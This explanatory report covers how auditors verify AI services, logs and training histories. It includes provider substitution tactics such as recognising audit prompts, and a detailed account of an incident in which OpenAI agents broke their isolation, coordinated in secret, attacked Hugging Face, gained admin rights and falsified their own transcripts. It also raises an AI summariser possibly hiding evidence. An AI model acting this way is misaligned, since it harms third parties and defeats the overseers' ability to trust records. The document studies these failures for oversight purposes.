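### Serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

An auditor can have the deployed model's exact weights and still be wrong about the service, because the infrastructure that runs the model also affects its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's serving infrastructure that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

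The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming feature that handled very long inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

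A misconfiguration on 25 August caused the second fault, which occasionally gave a high probability to words that should hardly ever appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The third involved the step that picks each next word from the most probable candidates. New code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable word. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault changed depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

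Examining the weights would have revealed none of this. Querying the service might also have missed it, depending on where and how the auditor sent the queries. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. On Anthropic's own service, where the early rate was 0.8 per cent, an auditor who sent 300 independently routed requests would have had a 91 per cent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. But the routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. An auditor who sent all 300 in one session might have had little more than a 1 per cent chance of reaching a wrong server.

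The auditor would then have had to notice that something was wrong. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations. The company said it would start running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve the public.

### Changes around the model in 2026

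Users of Claude Code complained again of worse answers in the spring of 2026, and this time the causes were in the software around the model. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays, and it reversed this on 7 April, The Decoder reports. On 26 March it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt to be less wordy, which hurt the quality of the model's code, and it removed the instruction on 20 April.

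These dates imply that Claude Code had five different default configurations in less than seven weeks. Anthropic says that the programming interface (API), which developers use to send requests directly to the models, was unaffected. An auditor who used the API in late March would therefore have tested the same models that Claude Code's users had, but in a better system.

According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's internal checks missed the faults because staff used different builds from the public, the reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the tests were too narrow to detect the 3 per cent drop in quality caused by the new instruction. If a model scores about 50 per cent, a tester needs about 4,400 independent questions for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of three percentage points in its true score.

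Some of the best outside evidence came from saved records. Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing it straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not verify all of Laurenzo's analysis, but the symptoms match closely.

*Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026) describes a class action in California that accuses Anthropic of wrongfully degrading its paid plans between 4 March and 6 May. 6 May is 16 days after the last fix Anthropic reported. A test of today's service cannot show what customers received in those 16 days, so the parties will need records from the time.

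### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights can check whether a service's answers look like that copy's, but can't expect them to be identical. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions to various services with random word choice switched off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. Different chips and software round numbers slightly differently, which occasionally changes a word, and everything after that word can then differ.

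Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the overall pattern of answers instead. Their test works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts, and use the same temperature and maximum length throughout. They used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the reference weights and ten from the service.
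3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same character.
4. Average these counts for pairs within the reference set (R), pairs within the service's set (S) and pairs with one answer from each (B). The distance between the sets is R + S − 2B.
5. Mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.

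The p-value is the share of shuffled distances that are at least as large as the original one. If both sets came from the same model, shuffling the labels "reference" and "service" should make little difference to the distance. Suppose answers within each set match at 12 positions on average, while answers from different sets match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If 8 of the 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.008, and the auditor has good evidence that the service differs from the reference.

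Very small samples cannot provide such evidence. If the reference returns "red" three times and the service returns "blue" three times, there are 20 ways to divide the six answers into two labelled sets of three. Two of them separate the colours completely, so the p-value is 2 in 20, or 0.1, even though the two sets have no answer in common.

In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting changes such as quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that a company adds to its output). Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tested 31 services that nine companies ran in the summer of 2024, offering four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each service with Meta's published weights at two levels of precision, and counted it as different only if it differed from both versions. Eleven services did, while fewer than one would be expected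 by chance at the error rates they set.

All four of Perplexity's services and three of Amazon's failed, while every service from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, and the paper states that its authors did not share the results with any of the companies before publication. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why or whether they are worse. One of Perplexity's services was about as far from the Llama weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but this does not mean Perplexity had swapped the model. Cai and colleagues write that even a reputable company's copy of the same model can be quite far from the reference because the company's software works differently. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the distance and the difference in accuracy on programming questions.

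### Deliberate substitution

A company can save money by charging for a large model and serving a smaller or compressed one. Cai and colleagues tried several ways of detecting this, and the simple ones failed. Classifiers trained to distinguish compressed models from the originals by their text were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking models to identify themselves usually produced the right model family but seldom the right size or precision. A system prompt identifying them as Llama often made other models give that answer.

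A dishonest company can also mix the two models by sending only a share r of requests to the substitute. The distance in the test above then shrinks to r² times its value under full substitution. If r is 20 per cent, the distance is only 4 per cent as large, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it. This explains why, when 20 per cent of the answers in Cai and colleagues' experiment came from a compressed model, the test flagged the mixture no more often than it would have flagged an honest service by mistake. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) deals with resellers that pass users' requests on to other companies' models. It tries to estimate the substitute's share of the traffic and to detect changed settings as well as changed models, using a benchmark of 16 models.

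The company might also recognise the audit. It can keep a list of known test questions, send those to the real model and send all other questions to the cheaper one. Cai and colleagues conclude that no method based on software alone reliably catches a company determined to cheat. They see more promise in secure hardware that attests to which model ran, though this needs the company's cooperation.

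### Allowing for random variation

Much of the difficulty comes from randomness that is present even in an honest service. Recent work tries to predict how large this honest variation should be, so that auditors can detect smaller deviations.

A model's answers vary partly because it picks each word by a random draw, which is determined by a number called the seed. *DiFR* (2025) has the service and the auditor use the same seed, so the auditor can work out which word the claimed model should have picked each time. Rounding should change the choice only when two words were almost tied, so frequent mismatches elsewhere suggest a different model or a fault. This test is stricter than comparing general patterns of answers, but not every service lets users set the seed.

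*DiFR* also describes a method by Zhu and colleagues that needs no shared seed. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a reference copy, then uses the reference model's probabilities to rank the service's answer among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. If the service's answers consistently rank near one end, they probably come from something other than the reference model.

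Rounding is the other main source of discrepancies. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far the actual run departs from a hypothetical run of the model at full precision, which would have exactly one correct result. Ordinary rounding should produce a stable, predictable spread of small errors, while a substituted or heavily compressed model should produce larger ones. The comparison has to keep both runs on the same text throughout, because otherwise a single different word would make everything after it look like an error.

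The probabilities a model assigns to candidate words reveal more than its text does, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest software-based evidence. But services can withhold them. In March 2025, OpenAI's API gave probabilities for up to 20 words at each step, while Anthropic's gave none.

### What a passed test means

If a service passes one of these tests, the auditor can conclude that any difference from the reference was too small for the test to detect, on those prompts and at that time. The auditor should report which differences the test could have detected, because finding no difference is a much weaker result if the test would have missed a service that sent one request in five to a cheaper model.

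Gao and colleagues' results depended on the choice of prompts. A Llama 3.1 service run by Fireworks passed on the Wikipedia extracts but failed on programming questions and general instructions. These tests also send requests through an API, so a pass is no evidence about an app that adds its own system prompt and filters. An auditor who wants to support a claim about the app has to test the app itself, preferably from ordinary accounts and in several separate sessions.

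### Auditing without a trusted reference

All the tests so far need a reference that the auditor trusts, and outsiders have none for closed models such as Claude. The developer could supply answers from what it says are the right weights. If these match the service's answers, two of the developer's systems agree, but the auditor still has only the developer's word that either runs the model described in the system card.

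The auditor can still find out whether the service has changed by comparing its answers with earlier ones. ZDNet Korea's *AI에도 지문 있다…몰래 바뀐 모델 잡아내는 기술 등장* describes Stability Monitor, a tool from Project VAIL and the University of Illinois that does this by repeating fixed prompts. The tool collects 800 answers at a time, converts each into a list of numbers, and measures the set's distance from an earlier set. It then uses shuffling to judge whether chance could explain the difference. In trials, its developers secretly changed the model family, the model version, the serving software and the precision, and the tool detected each change in the next set of answers. But it took 18 sets to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

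The developers also monitored several companies that served the same open model, Kimi K2, in November 2025. The service from Moonshot, the model's creator, never changed, while Deepinfra's changed almost every time they measured it. Deepinfra had passed all of Gao and colleagues' tests on other models the year before, so a company's good result on one model is weak evidence of how it will serve another. In December the tool detected a change at another company, Parasail, which confirmed to the developers that it had replaced hardware after a server failed.

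Repeated prompts cannot show that the service matched the examined model to begin with, because a company that served a compressed model from the first day would still look stable. A change in scores also does not necessarily mean a change in ability. Panin cites research in which the share of GPT-4's code that would run directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June 2023 because the model had begun to add extra formatting around the code.

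Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests an unchanged service every month and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 per cent. Stability Monitor reduces this problem by accumulating evidence before it reports a change.

Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated monitoring of this kind between full audits, with a fresh review after any major release or serious incident. To connect the monitoring to the audit, the auditor should collect the first set of answers during the main tests, using the same accounts and settings. A company can easily recognise a prompt that arrives every month. To make this harder, the auditor can collect answers to a large bank of ordinary-looking prompts at the start and repeat a different part of it each month.

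## Exported logs and transcripts

An auditor needs a log to learn what a service did for its users last month or how an AI agent behaved during an incident, because repeated prompts cannot show either. A log is a list of entries that software writes as events happen. Auditors usually receive an export of the log, which several programs and people have already handled.

### From event to auditor

Suppose a London company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. At 00:58 on 1 April 2026, the agent pays one of them £5,000. An auditor later asks for a log of all the agent's April payments. The entry for this payment can go wrong at any of six steps.

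| Step | How the entry could go wrong | Question that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The software notes that "the payments assistant" acted, but not which model version was running | Which system it concerns |
| Storage | The company deletes entries after 90 days, or an engineer changes the amount | Completeness or authenticity |
| Query | The servers keep time in UTC, an hour behind London in summer, so a search for April misses a payment logged at 23:58 on 31 March | Completeness |
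| Conversion | The export program lists a payment that needed two attempts as two payments | Accurate conversion |
| Redaction | Staff remove the supplier's name, so the auditor cannot match the payment to an invoice | Completeness |
| Delivery | Somebody edits the file before sending it | Authenticity |

A log is incomplete if the software crashes before it writes an entry, and an entry may be false if the agent can influence its own log. Staff can also run a correct query on the wrong system, such as a test server.

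Checking one step does not correct errors from an earlier one. If the auditor's file matches the company's export exactly, nothing changed during delivery, but the £5,000 payment is still missing because the query left it out. The auditor should ask for the text of the query and the number of entries before and after each step. Suppose the query returns 3,150 payments, the auditor's file has 3,148 rows, and the bank statement shows 3,151 payments. Two entries disappeared after the query, and at least one was lost during it or earlier. Equal totals would not prove that the file is complete, because the same time-zone error would bring in payments from just after midnight on 1 May, which could offset the missing ones.

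The auditor can test the whole chain at once by having the agent make a small payment at a known time and looking for it in the export. This works only if the staff who prepare the export don't know about the payment.

### The Hugging Face investigation

An AI company's logs are much harder to reconcile than a month of payments. In July 2026 OpenAI gave hacking tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of AI agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared software repository, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, then investigated what the agents had done and why.

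METR describes the terms in detail:

- The investigators spent six days in OpenAI's offices, over three visits.
- OpenAI set the period in scope, from 26 June to 13 July. Virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.
- The investigation covered seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They concerned the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.
- The investigators could not search OpenAI's data systems themselves. They could ask for datasets, and OpenAI supplied several.
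- They could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the work.

The investigators also had access that outside assessors often lack. They read transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that had at first blocked their analysis of hacking.

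A transcript can show that an agent uploaded a malicious file and what it wrote beforehand. But without access to the main model, the investigators could not rerun the same situation with one detail changed, so they could not test what had caused the behaviour or how often it would recur.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The evidence changed so much between visits that the investigators substantially rewrote their report twice.

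| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | The incident was large, but they could not say how much of it they had seen |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | How some agents reasoned about the attack and what kinds of messages they sent, but not how well they coordinated |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Which agents worked on which projects, in what order, and roughly how many joined the attack |

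On the first visit, OpenAI also supplied about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. The investigators asked for more and received the full 1.2 million late on the last day. In their first report, they said they could draw no confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how OpenAI had assembled the data.

On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader datasets, but they were willing to go ahead with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying it would need substantial extra time to collect everything. At that point, the published report might well have been based on 285 transcripts.

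On the second visit, the investigators learned that OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain or of the vulnerabilities that the agents used. To check what this search had missed, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six.

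Fifteen messages are too few for a good estimate, since three out of 15 is consistent with any true share from about 4 to 48 per cent. OpenAI then repeated the check on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25 per cent of them to agents in the set. Allowing for random error alone, the true figure would be between about 20 and 30 per cent. The search also missed some authors who were in the set, so METR gives the share of relevant activity as roughly 30 per cent.

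The search for the attack had therefore missed most of it. It had also selected the agents most likely to look like attackers, so the 285 transcripts could not be used to estimate what share of the board's users had taken part in it. According to the later figures, 700 of the 1,200 users had, or about 58 per cent.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search. It selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained both the message board's address and the letters that agents put at the start of their messages. This produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the main model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding the earlier set, which partly overlapped, gave the investigators about 1,300. Because the search rule is easy to state, another person with access could rerun it and see exactly what it leaves out.

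The larger set let the investigators follow a project from the agent that proposed it to the agents that worked on it. They had already seen agents tell one another to "hold" or "go" and veto one another's plans. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra says that until the third visit the investigators did not know whether these instructions had any effect or were "weird play-acting". Once they had the agents that wrote the messages and the agents that read them in one dataset, they could see that agents usually obeyed the instructions.

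Only on their third visit did the investigators discover that the agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsifications they found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An exact copy of a log reproduces any false entries in it, so an auditor also needs to know whether the system under investigation could write to its own record. An append-only log would help against later tampering, but not against entries that were false when written.

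Some rates cannot be calculated even from the final dataset. OpenAI selected its transcripts because the agents had encountered the message board, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents in the whole test found it. That calculation requires the total number of agents, which OpenAI has allowed to be published only as "tens of thousands". The share of agents that used the board would be about 6 per cent if there were 20,000 in total, but only 2 per cent if there were 60,000.

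### Tracing messages to their authors

The investigators repeated their completeness check on the larger set. They again drew 100 messages at random from the board's records for 7 to 13 July, leaving out fragments of shared files. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the action that had written each message, and tried other methods if the first search failed.

It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it found an agent in the set that had written the message, or a script that had posted it, but could not locate the action itself. One message remained without an author. (The more detailed breakdown in METR's report adds up to 101, so the report seems to have counted one message twice.)

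One miss in 100 does not prove that the set covers 99 per cent of the messages. Let c be the true share of messages whose authors are in the set. The chance of at most one miss in a random sample of 100 is

c^100 + 100(1 − c)c^99.

This equals 5 per cent when c is about 0.953. If coverage were lower, a sample this good would occur less than one time in 20. The investigators can therefore be 95 per cent confident that agents in their set wrote at least 95.3 per cent of the messages. METR writes "well over 95%", which fits the best estimate of 99 per cent but is slightly stronger than this lower limit supports.

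The set contains less of the agents' activity than this suggests, because a transcript in the set can still have gaps. Only 93 of the 100 messages had a matching action, which gives a lower limit of about 87 per cent. METR estimates a bit over 90 per cent.

Some of the gaps came from resets, which returned an agent's working environment, memory and transcript to an earlier state but left the messages it had posted since then on the board. One agent remarked in its reasoning that it saw messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Other transcripts seem to have been cut off early, since in one case a message appeared two hours after its author's transcript ended. Using a separate method, METR estimated that resets had erased 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board.

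The test required few resources for an investigation of this size. It showed the weakness of the 285 transcripts and gave good grounds for relying on the 1,300, although it measures only one kind of completeness.

The board had about 63,000 messages, excluding files, so at the lower limit nearly 3,000 of them could have come from agents outside the set. Because the test counts messages rather than agents, it cannot distinguish one agent that wrote them all from hundreds that each wrote a few.

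Sampling messages cannot detect agents that never posted. OpenAI's search would have found those that only opened the board, as long as its address appeared in their transcripts, but the sample cannot confirm this. Agents also used an earlier board, which was active about five hours before the main one, and some shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication through the software repository. METR's understanding is consistent with this estimate, but METR did not investigate it carefully.

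The test also cannot detect errors in the copy of the board, which OpenAI supplied. If half the messages had been missing from that copy, the investigators would have drawn their sample from the other half and could still have traced 99 out of 100. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran the repository, which probably made it possible to delete messages. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed. However, it had no transcripts from those last days and could not rule out that one had.

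An auditor can partly fill this gap by running the test in the other direction, drawing 100 posts at random from the transcripts and looking for each one in the copy of the board. If all 100 were there, the rule of three would imply that the copy contained at least about 97 per cent of the posts recorded in the transcripts. The test would not detect a message missing from both records, and it might not detect a deletion that affected very few messages.

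The matches also need to be reliable, because a mistaken match makes the set look more complete than it is, and the AI agent had instructions to keep trying when it found nothing. A person can easily check the 93 exact matches, because the text of the message should appear in the transcript, but the other six depend more on judgement.

### Rebuilding the messages and the timeline

The investigators had to convert OpenAI's copy further before they could analyse it. The agents could post only short strings of text, so they split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators' programs turned most of the 1.2 million entries back into about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. Counting each entry as a message would have overstated the traffic by a factor of about 17.

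A second dataset, built from the transcripts, gave a different count. The investigators had an AI model list the most important messages that agents wrote and read, which produced about 110,000 apparently distinct messages. METR thinks this is too many, mainly because it includes messages that agents tried to post but could not. An action can therefore appear in one record but not another even when neither is faulty. The board is a better source than the transcripts for what agents published, but a worse one for what they attempted.

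The 1.2 million entries were selected from about 20 million files and directories by their "zz" prefix, which the agents used to keep their messages at the top of the list. The investigators examined the rest only with an OpenAI researcher. They concluded that it did not look like deliberate communication, although the vast majority of it seemed related to cheating on hacking tasks.

The transcripts gave only an approximate start and end time, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly recover timestamps for individual actions in the time available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for instance by running a command that displays the date. They spaced the actions between two such moments evenly.

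The investigators tested this method by hiding known times one by one and predicting each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was around 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of predictions were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours out. These figures understate the method's error, because known times tend to occur close together and the test could not measure errors in long stretches without any. So they also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The known times were accurate to within a few seconds, and the estimates between them to within a few minutes.

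Twenty original values were enough to show that a reconstruction of many thousands was usable for most purposes, but it was still not reliable everywhere. An auditor can safely claim that one agent acted before another if the actions were an hour apart in a well-dated part of the transcripts, but should ask for the original times if they were two minutes apart.

### What the agents' reasoning changed

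Hugging Face had its own records of the attack. Its forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. According to early accounts, the agents' goal was to steal the benchmark's answers. Server logs are the original record of what happened on the servers, but they do not contain the agents' reasoning.

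The transcripts changed the explanation for the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers days before the attack. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* corrected Platformer's earlier account for this reason.

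Stealing answers was a less important aim than people first thought, but many agents had not ruled it out. An AI model labelled the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest period for recruits. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for around 60 per cent and solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

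Hugging Face's records were more useful for checking dates. The company reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the investigators found that the transcripts matched. This is better evidence than two matching files from OpenAI would be, because OpenAI did not control both records.

OpenAI's findings provide less corroboration than a separate investigation would. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that METR and Redwood's work informed its analysis. Both investigations also relied on records from OpenAI's systems, so an error in those records could appear in both. However, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

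### Summaries written by AI

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (pieces of words) long. AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them for the investigators, which added several layers of derived material between the log and the published report.

For each of 12 topics, such as deceiving humans or communicating outside the main board, the process was roughly as follows:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol read every section of every transcript and listed the entries that seemed relevant. It explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
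2. Another AI agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and looked up parts of the transcripts.
3. That agent wrote one or more documents with its conclusions and the best examples.
4. The investigators read what they could of these documents and checked some examples against the transcripts.

Information could be lost at every stage. A person was unlikely to see an entry that the model overlooked in the first step. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read or use much of the material on some topics.

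METR reports several errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified entries missed cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the message board.

False positives were easier to correct than missed cases, because a person can remove them by reading the search results, while finding missed cases means returning to the transcripts. A search for agents that considered warning a human about the hacking returned ten results, of which only three to six were real. None of these agents went on to warn anyone. The low count is still probably evidence that the behaviour was rare, since a common behaviour would have been hard to miss across so many transcripts. Testing the search on transcripts with known examples planted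 in them, as a positive control, would make this evidence stronger.

Some summaries were misleading but contained no false statements. One agent in the attack had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that summarised this episode did not make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI agent to review the case, and it suggested that the summary was, if anything, too alarming, because the other agents on the board had approved the submission. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

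There was also arguably a conflict of interest, because GPT-5.6 Sol was summarising evidence about an attack in which it had made up about 5 per cent of the agents. METR saw no specific sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the investigators would have found it very hard to tell if the model had been trying to keep the worst material from them.

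Using a model from another developer for part of the work would reduce this risk, although two models can miss the same things. A person could also read a random sample of complete transcripts before seeing any summary, then compare their findings with those of the AI agents. The investigators read some randomly chosen extracts, but AI agents had selected most of what they read.

*How good are slop vestigators* has since tested how well AI models can do such work by giving them data about a group of misbehaving agents and scoring their findings. The best models covered up to 51 per cent of the findings, and results improved with more time and more capable models. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from inside a company, even when the researchers altered the data to point to Anthropic. This is a reason to compare models from several developers, though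 it doesn't show that OpenAI's models were protecting the company.

The score probably overstates how well a model would handle a real investigation alone. A reader pointed out in a comment on *How good are slop vestigators* that the models mostly receive a fixed dataset. In METR's case, much of the difficulty was noticing that the first dataset was incomplete and deciding what to ask for next.

The investigators argue that without AI summaries, they would have left nearly all the transcripts unread. They still think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. Their argument is persuasive for the broad account, which many messages and transcripts support, but weaker for a single anecdote that nobody checked against the original.

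### Redaction and the published record

OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no evidence to the contrary. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 for intellectual property reasons. The investigators paraphrased some of the others.

A paraphrase is a converted record, so METR puts each one in curly brackets and shows where it was unsure of the meaning. In one case the investigators left out a passage because they didn't understand it well enough to paraphrase it without false precision.

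A smaller problem was that the investigators worked in OpenAI's offices and could not look things up after they left. They had to reconstruct one quoted message from two fragments and were not sure that they had joined them correctly. They also could not confirm that another agent had carried out a risky experiment it had apparently agreed to. An auditor who expects to lose access should record the exact location of every quoted passage before leaving, so that the company can retrieve the passages later.

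METR says at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This does not rule out other removals. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report*, METR let companies remove several details that supported its main claims without marking each removal, because it did not consider those details important enough to the conclusions about risk.

### Scope and independence

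The report drew criticism for what the investigators had not been allowed to examine. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Platformer notes that between 13 and 19 July the agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster. The public knows little about what they did with that access, because the period was outside METR's scope and OpenAI has said little about it.

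METR also lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's planned remedies as out of scope. Critics especially objected that the investigators could not ask whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced it. One argued that the investigators should have withdrawn when they learned that similar behaviour had begun before the period they were allowed to study.

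Other critics said the work was not independent at all. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and the computing credits, and could remove passages from the text. It could also choose not to invite METR back.

The investigators reply that they took no payment, that OpenAI answered their questions openly, and that it twice invited them back to deal with gaps they had identified. They regard the exercise as an excellent precedent. They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive claims.

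The criticism of the report's scope is correct but does not undermine its findings about 7 to 13 July. The report is not evidence about the weeks before or after, and it does not explain what caused the behaviour. Withdrawing in protest might have put pressure on OpenAI, but it would also have left the public with only the company's account.

The report's independence is harder to settle. A company that wanted a favourable report would have had little reason to confirm that its first selection held only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity and then provide the rest. But readers cannot see the removed passages or judge how the investigators' worries affected the wording. The admission about drafting is a reason to trust the report's figures and account of events more than its tone.

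The exact prompt that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents is still not public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits it. METR describes the instructions only in general terms, as telling agents to use one particular vulnerability in each task and warning that other approaches would fail.

METR proposed a standard for such investigations in July, before this one began. Readers can use The Decoder's account of that proposal to compare what METR wanted with what it received.

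| What METR said a thorough investigation needs | What it had in this case |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, with most of the relevant activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, as training was out of scope |
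| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |

METR had also said that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. As a narrower investigation, this one did well. Access to the main model would probably have been the most valuable addition, because investigators could have recreated the conditions and seen whether the behaviour returned. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, which suggests that the weights still exist and that a later investigation could use them.

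## What can be established about a training run's history

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could describe what OpenAI's agents did but not how training had produced that behaviour, because training was outside their scope. Even an auditor whose scope includes training often has only the finished model and the developer's account of how it was trained. A statement such as "we trained the model as described" combines at least six claims, each with a different original record.

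| Claim about the run | Original record | What the finished model can add |
|---|---|---|
| Which data the developer used | The data files in the order the run read them, and the filtering logs | Sometimes proof that the data included a text, hardly ever proof that they did not |
| How much computing the run took | The cluster's job, chip and power records | The number of parameters, which is one input to an estimate |
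| What training rewarded | The scoring code, the exact inputs it received and the scores it gave | Hints, which usually have several possible explanations |
| Which model the run started from | The first checkpoint and the launch settings | Often good statistical evidence |
| What changed, and when | Dated versions of the code, settings and checkpoints | Very little |
| Whether there were other runs | Records of all the company's computing | Almost nothing |

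The last claim is the hardest to check, because even perfect records of one run are no evidence about any other. A company may have trained five versions and described only the one it released. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to a company's compute allocation, where an undeclared run is most likely to show up.

### Why the final weights are not a history

The clearest argument that auditors cannot determine from a model's weights which data its developer used comes from research on machine unlearning, which means removing the effect of someone's data from a trained model. European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, but retraining a large model from scratch for each request is expensive. Some researchers therefore proposed adjusting the weights directly, and considered this successful if the result was close to a model trained without the data.

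Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, objected that the same weights can come from different datasets. Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of b examples, works out how each one would change the weights (its gradient), and applies the average:

new weights = old weights − η × (sum of the b gradients) / b,

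where η is the step size. Only the average affects the model. Two examples that would move a weight by 1 and by 3 have the same effect together as two that would each move it by 2.

Thudi and colleagues call two datasets forgeable if examples from one can replace examples from the other while leaving every training update the same, within a small allowed error. If a dataset that contains a particular example and one that lacks it are forgeable, even a full list of the run's checkpoints and batches cannot prove that the developer never used that example, because either dataset could have produced nearly the same checkpoints.

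"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure, and that a company claiming it needs auditable evidence that it carried the procedure out. The same reasoning applies to a developer that claims to have filtered hazardous biology out of its training data.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, examined whether a false training history could pass a check. The checker loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the next step with the batch in the developer's record, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. Rounding differences keep even an accurate record from matching exactly, so a forgery must produce errors no larger than those differences.

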